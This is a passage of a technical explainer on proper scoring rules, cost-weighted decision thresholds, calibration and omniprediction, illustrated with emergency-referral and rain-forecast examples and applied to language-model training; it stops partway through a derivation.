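# Proper scoring rules and consequence-weighted loss in AI decisions

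## Probabilities, actions and the cost of mistakes

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Atmospheric scientists worked out much of the method because weather services needed a fair way to compare forecasters. Machine-learning developers also use these formulas to train models, adjusting a model's parameters until its average score on the data is as good as possible. Most AI systems trained this way are predictors, which their owners then use to act or to advise people who act. Some wrong actions have far worse consequences than others. Sending a healthy patient to an emergency department wastes an afternoon, while keeping a patient with a heart attack at home can be fatal. A consequence-weighted loss is any training or evaluation formula that weights an error by the consequences of the action it leads to. Statisticians, physicians and machine-learning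 researchers disagree about whether to account for these consequences when training a predictor or only when using its predictions.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy in machine-learning papers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it stays dry. Lower is better for both scores. The standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), uses the opposite sign and treats scores as rewards to maximise,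 but most later work minimises them, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident errors. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.01 and it rains, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.61. At a probability of 0.0001, the Brier score rises only to just under 1, while the log loss doubles to 9.21. At zero, the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite.

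What makes both of them respectable is properness. Let p be the true probability of the event, q the stated one, and ℓ(q, y) the loss when the outcome is y. The expected loss from stating q is

$$L(q; p) = p\,\ell(q, 1) + (1 - p)\,\ell(q, 0).$$

A scoring rule is proper if no stated probability q gives a lower expected loss than the true probability p, and strictly proper if every other q gives a higher one. If the true probability of rain is 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. The expected log loss is 0.61 for 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The definition uses expected loss because a forecast of 0.9 still scores better than 0.7 on any day it rains.

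Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. When the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. A forecaster whose pay depended on this rule would do best to claim certainty of rain whenever it was more likely than not.

Gneiting and Raftery describe two uses for a strictly proper score. It can rank existing forecasts, or it can serve as the objective when fitting a model to data. Maximum likelihood is an example of the second use, with log loss as the score.

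### From a probability to an action

Nothing in either formula refers to what anyone will do with the forecast. For that we need a cost table. Take a clinic that must decide whether to send a patient to the emergency department, with two possible states of the patient and two possible actions:

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0 | C_FA |
| Do not refer | C_miss | 0 |

C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, acting when there was no need, and C_miss is the cost of a miss, failing to act when there was. The zeros for correct decisions are a convention. A correct referral also uses an ambulance and a bed, but the costs affect the choice only through the difference within each column, which is how much worse it is to hold back when the emergency is real, or to refer when it is not. The costs don't have to be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*,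 mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

If the probability of an emergency is p, referring has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FA, since it is a mistake only when there is no emergency. Not referring has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Referring is at least as cheap when (1 − p)·C_FA ≤ p·C_miss, and solving for p gives the threshold:

$$p \ge p^{*} = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}.$$

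Doubling both costs does not change the threshold p*, which depends only on the ratio of C_miss to C_FA. When that ratio is 10:1, p* is 1/11.

Now let a patient arrive whose probability of an emergency is 0.12, and set the cost of a false alarm at 1.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.500 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Do not refer |
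| 5:1 | 0.167 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Do not refer |
| 10:1 | 0.091 | 0.88 | 1.20 | Refer |

The evidence about the patient is the same in all three rows. Out of 100 such patients, 12 have an emergency, so referring everyone means 88 needless trips and referring no one means 12 misses. The clinic switches to referring everyone once a miss is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a needless trip. At 10:1, it therefore refers people who probably don't have an emergency. Elkan says the essence of cost-sensitive decisions is that it can be right to act as if the less likely state were true, as when a bank blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

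The formula can also be used to work out the cost ratio that a threshold implies. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to choose the more extensive operation when the estimate reaches 10%. This means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, a cost ratio of 9:1. Clinicians consulted from different countries gave thresholds for this same decision ranging from 5% to 40%, which imply cost ratios from 19:1 to 1.5:1.

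Cost tables can mistakenly treat forgone profit as money lost. Elkan criticizes the table that came with a public dataset of German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to turning away a good customer, and 0 to any other outcome. The 5 is money lost, but the 1 is forgone profit, because turning an applicant away leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was. Elkan calls the table erroneous, which seems too strong for a single lending decision, since lending is the better choice below a 1/6 chance of default under both the table and the cash accounts. The table becomes misleading when someone compares total costs across different sets of applicants, because differences in those totals no longer match differences in the bank's cash. Such totals can fairly compare two models only on the same cases.

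### Calibration and discrimination

The threshold rule assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated. If the event happens in only 5% of the cases where the model predicts 0.12, the clinic will take the wrong action even though it applies the right rule.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the condition. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases that need action above cases that do not. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

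A model can rank patients correctly but be poorly calibrated, or be calibrated but unable to tell patients apart. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* imagines a model that gives a high-risk patient 7% and a low-risk patient 1%, when the observed frequencies are 70% and 10%. The model gets the order and the sevenfold ratio right, but at the 10:1 threshold of 9.1%, the clinic refers neither patient when it should refer both. A model that gives every patient the average rate has the opposite problem. If 12% of the clinic's patients have emergencies and the model estimates 0.12 for every patient, it is calibrated but cannot tell them apart, and at 10:1 the clinic refers everyone.

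AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it cannot detect the first kind of failure. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave its AUROC of 0.91 unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for the operation they need.

Less extreme versions of this happen in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for QRISK2. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the model that selects almost twice as many men for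 treatment, many of them with an actual risk below the threshold.

Miscalibration is often easier to fix than wrong ranking. Recalibration uses labelled cases to adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it, for example by shifting them all down. Such a shift can't correct the order of two patients the model has ranked wrongly.

### How developers train a language model

The models in the diagnosis example output the probability of one event. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to minimise the log loss on each token in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. For Llama 3, that text contained more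 than 15 trillion tokens, from a vocabulary of 128,000. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of the token log losses. Developers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4.

Most of an AI system's capability still comes from this first stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods of building AI mostly harness the results of training a predictor on a very large corpus, and he proposes perplexity as a measure that developers should share and compare.

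The later stages turn the predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, again using log loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model is trained, also with log loss, to predict the probability that they will prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the language model generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that receive a high reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists mathematical reasoning and software tool use among the skills that developers now strengthen at this stage, alongside agreement with human preferences.

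*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that the basic update for training on reward has the same gradient as training by log loss, except that each generated response is weighted by its reward. That weight can easily be made to reflect how serious a mistake is. Ordinary pretraining has no such weight, so for a given probability, a wrong digit in a drug dose adds as much to the loss as a wrong adjective in a hotel review. But a reward grades an output, and it is not a proper scoring rule unless someone designs it to be one. A reward that gives one point for each correct answer and ignores stated confidence does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

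When someone asks a chatbot for a probability and it answers "12%", that figure is itself a piece of text. Pretraining scored the model on how well it predicted such text, not on whether 12% of similar patients turned out to have an emergency. A language model's stated belief, the probability it reports when asked, may therefore be badly calibrated even if its next-token probabilities are good. It may also differ from the probability implied by the model's actions.

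### Where costs can enter

The clinic could put its 10:1 ratio into the training loss, so that errors on real emergencies count for more while the model is learning. Or it could leave training unchanged and put the ratio into the decision rule, by referring patients at a probability of 0.091 instead of 0.5.

The costs can also be included in a language model's prompt. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must choose whether to intervene. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The prompt doesn't give the resulting threshold of 0.091, so the model has to estimate the probability of dropout, derive the threshold from the costs, and compare the two. It can make a mistake at any of these steps.

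The last place a cost ratio appears is evaluation, the test a developer uses to choose between models. The ratio is present even when nobody has chosen it. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which implies a ratio of 1:1. In a clinic where 12% of patients have emergencies, a model that refers nobody is 88% accurate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two not about health, more than half of the papers evaluating yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules were rare at all three.

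Hardly anyone would defend a 1:1 cost ratio for an emergency clinic or dispute that its costs should affect whom it refers. The disagreement is over whether the costs should change what the predictor learns or only what people do with its predictions. One approach is to fit probabilities as accurately as possible by log loss, then apply the costs through the decision threshold. Another replaces log loss with a different proper score, one that gives more weight to accuracy around the thresholds where decisions change. The third, which its proponents call decision-focused learning, trains the predictor directly on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions.

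## The case for fitting probabilities by log-likelihood and applying costs afterwards

The first reason to keep costs out of training is that the developer seldom knows what users' mistakes will cost. Two hospitals may run the same model with different cost tables, and either may revise its table after training has ended.

### Why the true probabilities minimise log loss

Let an event have several possible outcomes with true probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let a forecaster state q₁, q₂ and so on. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the expected log loss in two:

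$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}}_{\text{divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy is the loss that remains for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra loss from stating q instead. To prove log loss strictly proper, it is enough to show that the divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The logarithm never exceeds the straight line x − 1, and touches it only at x = 1. Therefore

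$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0,$$

with equality only when every q matches its p. In the rain example, where the true probability is 0.7, the entropy is 0.611. Stating 0.5 adds a divergence of 0.082, and stating 0.9 adds 0.154.

Expected log loss is the entropy of the outcomes plus the model's divergence from the true probabilities. The divergence can't be computed directly because nobody observes those probabilities. But the entropy is the same for every model that predicts the same cases from the same information, so the difference between two models' average log losses estimates the difference in their divergences, which lets developers rank the models. One model's log loss is harder to interpret on its own, since 0.6 could come from perfect forecasts of uncertain events or poor forecasts of predictable ones.

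The Brier score splits similarly, with (p − q)² in place of the divergence, so properness alone is not a reason to prefer log loss.

### Only the probability of what happened

Log loss is local, meaning it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. When there are three or more possible outcomes, it is the only proper scoring rule with this property, apart from versions of log loss rescaled or shifted by a constant.

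The proof is short if the loss is a smooth function. Suppose the loss when outcome i happens is f(qᵢ). If the rule is proper, the expected loss is lowest when the forecast q equals the true probabilities p, so moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another at that point must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. This requires p·f′(p) to be the same for every outcome. With two outcomes, the condition only links p to 1 − p, and many functions meet it, including the Brier score's. With three, it must hold for any two probabilities that sum to less than 1. Two values too large to occur together, such as 0.8 and 0.9, can each occur alongside 0.05, so p·f′(p) has the same value everywhere. If that value is −c, then f(p) must be −c·ln p plus a constant.

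d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, credit the result to John McCarthy, who published it in 1956. José Bernardo gave a version for continuous quantities in 1979.

It is less clear whether a score should be local. Suppose a patient with chest pain turns out to have indigestion, and two models both gave indigestion a probability of 0.6. One gave the remaining 0.4 to a heart attack and the other gave it to a strained muscle. Their log losses are equal, but a clinic following the first model would have sent the patient to the emergency department. A defender of log loss can reply that the misplaced 0.4 will be penalized over many patients, because a model that gives strained muscles too little probability will score badly when a patient has one. That is true on average, but it makes locality more a matter of convenience than of principle. As d'Eon and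 colleagues point out, other theorists have derived the Brier score or the spherical score from different axioms.

### Adding up over tokens and patients

The token losses in pretraining add up to the loss of the whole passage because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum:

$$-\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If a model gives the first of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, it gives the pair 0.1. The log losses of the tokens, 0.693 and 1.609, add up to the log loss of the pair, which is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. Squared errors don't add up this way. The tokens' squared shortfalls from 1 are 0.25 and 0.64, which total 0.89, but the pair's is 0.81.

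The divergences at each token, averaged over beginnings of the passage drawn from the true distribution, also sum to the divergence for the whole passage. Developers who fit one token at a time are therefore fitting the distribution of whole passages, including any diagnosis or software command that takes several tokens to write. The way they split words into tokens doesn't change the sum, provided the model gives each word the same total probability.

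For independent patients, as for tokens, the total log loss over a dataset is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to all the outcomes together, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. Statisticians value this method because it is efficient. In large samples, and under standard regularity conditions, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance, as long as the family of models being fitted includes the true probabilities.

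The advantage comes from the slopes of the two losses. If the model states p and the outcome is y, log loss changes with p at a rate proportional to (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), and the Brier score at a rate proportional to y − p. The denominator p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, so log loss gives more weight to errors where outcomes are less noisy. Suppose a clinic already knows that the risk in one group is exactly 45 percentage points higher than in another, and wants to estimate both risks from equal numbers of patients. The true risks are 0.05 and 0.50. Each low-risk patient is more informative, because the variance of outcomes is 0.0475 in that group and 0.25 in the other. Log loss gives the low-risk group about five times the weight, while the Brier score weights both equally. In large samples, the clinic would need about 86% more patients with the Brier score to match the precision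 of log loss.

The advantage depends on the 45-point gap being right. d'Eon and colleagues stress that the usual argument for likelihood assumes the model family contains the true model, which is rarely the case for the simple, interpretable models of human behaviour they study. They recommend evaluating those models by the squared error between predicted and observed frequencies, but still consider scoring rules such as log loss suitable for training.

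### A gambler whose cost is log loss

Log loss is convenient for statisticians, but it also measures exactly what matters to one kind of decision-maker, a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Kelly (1956) described this gambler in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, four years after I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic fee for forecasters.

The gambler spreads the whole capital over the possible outcomes, putting a fraction aᵢ on outcome i, where each dollar on the winning outcome returns αᵢ dollars. If outcome i happens, the capital is multiplied by aᵢαᵢ. Over many bets it grows at the rate

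$$\sum_i p_i \ln(a_i \alpha_i) = \sum_i p_i \ln a_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \alpha_i .$$

The gambler has no control over the second sum. The first is minus the expected log loss of a forecaster who states the fractions a as probabilities, so the growth rate is highest when the fractions equal the true probabilities. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the odds affect how much money the gambler makes but not the best way to divide the bets.

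If the true probability of rain is 0.7 and bets pay even money, a gambler who splits all their money 70/30 between rain and no rain each time gains about 8.6% per bet, compounded over the long run. One who splits it 90/10 loses about 6.9% per bet. The difference between their logarithmic growth rates is 0.154, the divergence from the earlier example. Putting everything on rain each time gives the highest expected capital, but it bankrupts the gambler on the first dry day. The log loss for forecasting rain with certainty is also infinite on that day.

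*lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same arithmetic to a prediction market that pays traders by a logarithmic score multiplied by a constant b. A trader who learns something relevant can expect to earn b times the reduction in entropy, so b is the price of a unit of information.

Kelly noted that if the gambler's wife allowed him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. An emergency clinic is in a similar position, because its mistakes add up from week to week and do not compound. Kelly also observed that engineers were designing radar detectors to transmit as much information as possible, and wrote: "Without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified." The betting argument justifies log loss for a gambler who reinvests his winnings,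 but the clinic needs a different justification.

### One predictor for every cost table

Let x be everything the predictor knows about a case, a(x) the action taken and C(a, y) the cost of that action when the outcome is y. The average cost of any decision rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(a(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, C(a(x),y)\Big].$$

Each case contributes its own term to the average, and the action in one case does not affect the term of another. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost in each case therefore minimises the average. That choice depends on x only through the probabilities p(y | x). Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls these probabilities a sufficient statistic, meaning that once users have them, knowing anything else about the case cannot improve the decision. With the emergency clinic's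 two actions and cost table, the best choice is to refer when the probability is at or above the threshold p*. The proof places no restriction on C, so it covers every cost table.

Applying costs afterwards also allows for actions that nobody had thought of during training. Suppose the clinic, with its cost ratio of 10:1, introduces a call-back the next morning. A call-back has a cost of 0.3 if there was no emergency and 4 if there was, because the delay does harm but less than a complete miss. Sending the patient home then has the lowest expected cost below a probability of 0.048, calling back has the lowest between 0.048 and 0.149, and referring has the lowest above that. The clinic used to refer a patient with a probability of 0.12 and would now call them back instead. It can make this change in an afternoon without altering the model.

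Different users can share the model for the same reason. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an infection test. The risk that should make someone skip a stroll differs from the risk that should keep them away from work in a nursing home. A model trained to output only "yes" or "no" at one cost ratio is of little use at another. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows how much a yes-or-no answer can hide. It combines two probabilities reported for the same question, 0.3 and 0.8, by several standard formulas. Averaging gives 0.55 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. Both lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5, so a developer checking accuracy would see no difference, but a user with a threshold of 0.6 would act only on the second.

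Even users who don't want to minimise average cost can use the same probabilities. Simeone considers an agent that wants the best result it can guarantee with, say, 95% probability. The agent can plan for the worst case within a set of outcomes that has at least that probability, and it can use the true probabilities to choose the best such set.

### When the probabilities are only approximately right

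The weakness in this argument is that it assumes we know the true probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues note that learning them from a sample is impossible in general, because data and computing power are both too limited. In practice, we need to know which weaker property would be enough to let us apply costs afterwards.

Calibration is an obvious candidate. When a calibrated model outputs 0.12, the event happens in 12% of those cases. A user who sees only the number has to treat them all alike, so the best single action is the one that is best at a probability of 0.12. Simeone proves the general result that no rule based only on a calibrated model's output can do better on average than treating that output as the true probability. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) therefore describes calibration as a bridge between the experts who build a model and the people who use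 it with costs of their own.

The guarantee holds only on average and only for users who see nothing but the model's output. A model that gives everyone the average rate passes the test, as in the first clinic example.

A good score does not protect users from bad decisions if the forecasts are uncalibrated. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which an event happens half the time and a forecaster, who always says either 0 or 1, is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. A user for whom a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm would act on any forecast of 0.1 or above. Over 100 cases, following the forecaster leads to 10 misses and 10 false alarms, for a total cost of 100 if each false alarm costs 1. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the user would always act, which leads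 to 50 false alarms and costs 50.

This forecaster has an infinite log loss. If it forecasts 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, the decisions stay the same and its log loss is 0.640, against 0.693 for the constant forecast. Its log loss is then better than the constant forecast's, but the user's costs are twice as high. This happens because the forecaster is overconfident, as the event occurs in 20% of the cases where it forecasts 0.05. With that 0.05 corrected to 0.20, the user acts every time and the cost falls back to 50.

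Kleinberg and colleagues generalise this. They show that the loss to a user who always takes the best action for the stated probability is a proper scoring rule. They define the U-calibration error of a series of forecasts as its largest excess loss, under any bounded proper scoring rule, compared with always forecasting the average frequency. Keeping this error low therefore limits every user's excess loss, whatever their costs. Good calibration guarantees a low U-calibration error, because no user's excess loss is more than four times the calibration error when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. But good calibration isn't necessary. Moving every forecast of 0.5 a different tiny amount towards the actual outcome can greatly increase the calibration error, because each forecast then forms its own group, but it leaves no user worse off.

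U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration. In the worst case over T forecasts, its total error need only grow in proportion to √T, while calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528. But the benchmark is modest, so a U-calibrated forecaster may do little better than a table of average frequencies.

Full calibration requires that, among all cases given the same list of probabilities, each outcome occurs as often as predicted. The data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, so developers often check only the probability of the most likely outcome. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this weaker check is enough for users who only choose between naming an outcome and saying "I don't know". A hospital deciding whether to treat a skin lesion also needs accurate probabilities for the less likely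 diagnoses, because some of them are dangerous.

Their alternative, decision calibration, requires only that the average loss users would expect if the predictions were correct equals the average loss they actually incur, for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen set. Users then know their average loss in advance, and none of them could do better on average by using a decision rule meant for another user's loss function. If users choose among at most K actions, the amount of data required grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes.

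The method searches for the division of predictions into K groups, one for each action, that makes the average prediction within the groups differ most from what happened. It shifts the predictions in each group to correct the error, then repeats the search until no large errors remain. Zhao and colleagues tried this on an image classifier for seven types of skin lesion that was already about 90% accurate. Before recalibration, a hospital using it to decide whether to treat would generally have incurred much larger losses than the predictions implied. Over 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, about five rounds of correction narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss. The decisions improved only slightly, and the main gain was that users could tell how large their losses would be. Results on random loss functions are also weak evidence about the lopsided losses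 that a real hospital faces.

Some users must stay within limits, such as a fixed number of beds, while also minimizing their losses. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) extends decision calibration to these users by also requiring predictions to be unbiased in cases where an action is predicted to break a user's limits. This bounds both the excess loss and the total violation of the limits for all users at once.

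None of these guarantees ensures that the model has extracted all it could from the data. Gopalan and colleagues introduced a higher standard, omniprediction, which is defined relative to a class of comparison rules, such as all linear ones, and a family of loss functions. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, a simple adjustment of its output does almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss.

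They illustrate the difficulty with an event whose probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements between 0.1 and 1. At a cost ratio of 1:1 a user should act when x₁ is at least x₂, and at 4:1 when x₁ is at least a quarter of x₂. A linear score, which adds up the measurements with fixed weights, can match one of these boundaries but not both. The usual recalibration methods cannot fix this, because they relabel the scores without changing which cases share a score.

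Their solution is multicalibration, a condition first developed for fairness. It requires predictions to be calibrated overall and within every subgroup that the comparison rules can pick out. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for a broad family of convex losses, even though costs are not used in constructing it. A fairly weak learning method is enough to build one, as long as it can find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever a good rule exists. The resulting predictor is more complicated than the rules it is compared with, and in the example above it cannot be linear.

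Later work has mostly made such predictors easier to obtain. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the appeal as learning a single model and choosing the loss later. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends efficient methods to events with more than two outcomes, provided an efficient algorithm exists for the corresponding online learning problem. The comparison class remains essential. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) aims to serve every user who takes the predictions at face value, and notes that matching the best possible decisions for all these users quickly becomes intractable as the number of variables describing each case grows.

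These theorems support applying costs after prediction more than they support log loss. Training by log loss does not by itself produce a multicalibrated model, so the developer may have to check and correct the model afterwards.

### Recalibrate before comparing

Recalibration, the simplest correction, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a clinic's patients fall into two groups of equal size, with true risks of 0.05 and 0.15. Model A assigns every patient a risk of 0.10. Model B assigns 0.02 to the low-risk group and 0.40 to the high-risk group, so it separates the groups but exaggerates the difference between them. Recalibrating B replaces its predictions with the frequencies observed in each group.

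| | Log loss | Cost per patient at 3:1 | Cost per patient at 10:1 | Cost per patient at 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.393 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 1.175 |
| Model B, recalibrated | 0.311 | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.90 |

At a 10:1 cost ratio, the threshold is 0.091. A clinic using model A refers everyone, so among 1,000 patients it makes 900 needless referrals and misses nobody, for a total cost of 900. With model B it refers only the high-risk group, making 425 needless referrals and missing 25 patients, for a total cost of 675. Anyone choosing by log loss would still pick A, because 0.083 of B's 0.393 is a penalty for exaggerated probabilities. Recalibration removes that penalty but doesn't improve A, which is already calibrated. After recalibration, B has both the lower log loss and the lower cost.

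The clinic should recalibrate B even though its decisions at 10:1 stay the same, because B's original numbers only happen to fall on the right sides of 0.091. The other columns show that with those numbers, the clinic would refer the high-risk group at 3:1 when it should refer nobody, and send the low-risk group home at 30:1 when it should refer everyone. After recalibration, B is at least as good as A at all three ratios.

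Of two calibrated models, the one with the lower log loss can still lead to worse decisions. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treating a patient is a risk of about 0.09. One model may separate patients better around that threshold and the other around 0.5. Log loss averages over both regions, so the second model can have the lower log loss even though the first is better for this decision.

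A clinic could instead keep B's original numbers and search for the threshold that gives the lowest total loss on past cases. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the model. But that threshold suits only one cost ratio, while recalibrated probabilities can be used with any. A standard way to recalibrate a model with a single score is to sort the cases by score and merge neighbouring groups whenever their observed frequencies are in the wrong order. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that this decades-old procedure, called pool adjacent violators, yields an omnipredictor relative to every adjustment that preserves the order of the scores.

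Recalibration works only with enough labelled cases. With 500 patients in each group, the observed frequencies would almost certainly fall on the correct sides of the 10:1 threshold. With 50 in each, either group's frequency would land on the wrong side about one time in ten.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the probabilities are correct, or at least calibrated for the people they are applied to. Flores and colleagues state that the event must be as common in use as it was in training. If emergencies double during a heatwave, a case that the model still scores at 0.06 may have a true probability above the threshold. A model too simple to express the true probabilities will also be inaccurate for some cases, and the training loss influences which ones.

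The probabilities must also be for the event that the decision depends on. A model trained on hospital records predicts which patients received a diagnosis, so it may give low probabilities to people whose illness doctors tend to overlook. Language models have a more basic version of this problem because pretraining scores them on predicting text. A model may learn the probability that a forum reply recommends an ambulance, but no choice of threshold can turn that into the probability that the patient needs one.

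Someone still has to apply a threshold that reflects the consequences of each decision. If a clinic's software refers only patients whose estimated risk is above 0.5, a patient at 0.12 goes home however accurate the estimate is. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions but not pursue goals, leaves room to apply the threshold outside the predictor. A language model that sends messages or deletes files on its own has no separate step like this unless its developer adds one.

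## The case for a proper score weighted toward the decisions at stake

Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events counts some mistakes as worse than others, including log loss, whose formula doesn't mention the harm a mistake causes. Each rule averages the losses from decisions over many possible ratios of the harm of a false alarm to the harm of a miss, and the rules differ only in how they weight those ratios. Supporters of a weighted score still want models to output accurate probabilities, but they want developers to choose the weights to suit the decisions at stake.

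### Every proper score averages over cost ratios

Suppose that acting costs c, whether or not it was needed, and that failing to act in an emergency costs 1. Flores and colleagues take this set-up from a 1922 paper on weather warnings. A false alarm wastes c, and a miss wastes 1 − c because acting would have cost c anyway. These two costs add to 1, so the threshold C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss) is c.

A user with threshold c acts if the forecast q is at least c. If the event happens, that user loses 1 − c when q is below c, and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't happen, the user loses c when q is at or above c. Now average these losses over users with different thresholds, giving threshold c a weight of w(c). When the event happens, the only users who lose are those with thresholds above q, because they did not act. When it doesn't happen, the only ones who lose are those with thresholds up to q, because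 they did. The average losses are

$$\ell(q,1)=\int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad \ell(q,0)=\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² and q², the two values of the Brier score. With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integrand becomes 1/c and the second 1/(1 − c), so the losses are those of log loss, −ln q and −ln(1 − q). Because of the factor of 2, the Brier score is twice the average loss over evenly spread thresholds. When a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the Brier score is 0.09 and the average loss is 0.045.

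Any average of this kind is proper, because users who hear the true probability p take the cheaper action. For a user with threshold c, the expected costs of holding back and acting differ by p − c. A forecast q that differs from p misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between the two, and each of them loses |p − c|. The excess loss from stating q is therefore

$$L(q;p)-L(p;p)=\int_q^p (p-c)\,w(c)\,dc,$$

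which is never negative. It is positive for every wrong forecast, making the score strictly proper, if w puts some weight on every interval of thresholds.

The converse also holds. If a smooth score is proper, its expected loss has zero slope at q = p, which means that p·ℓ′(p, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ′(p, 0) = 0. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{-\ell'(p,1)}{1-p}=\frac{\ell'(p,0)}{p}.$$

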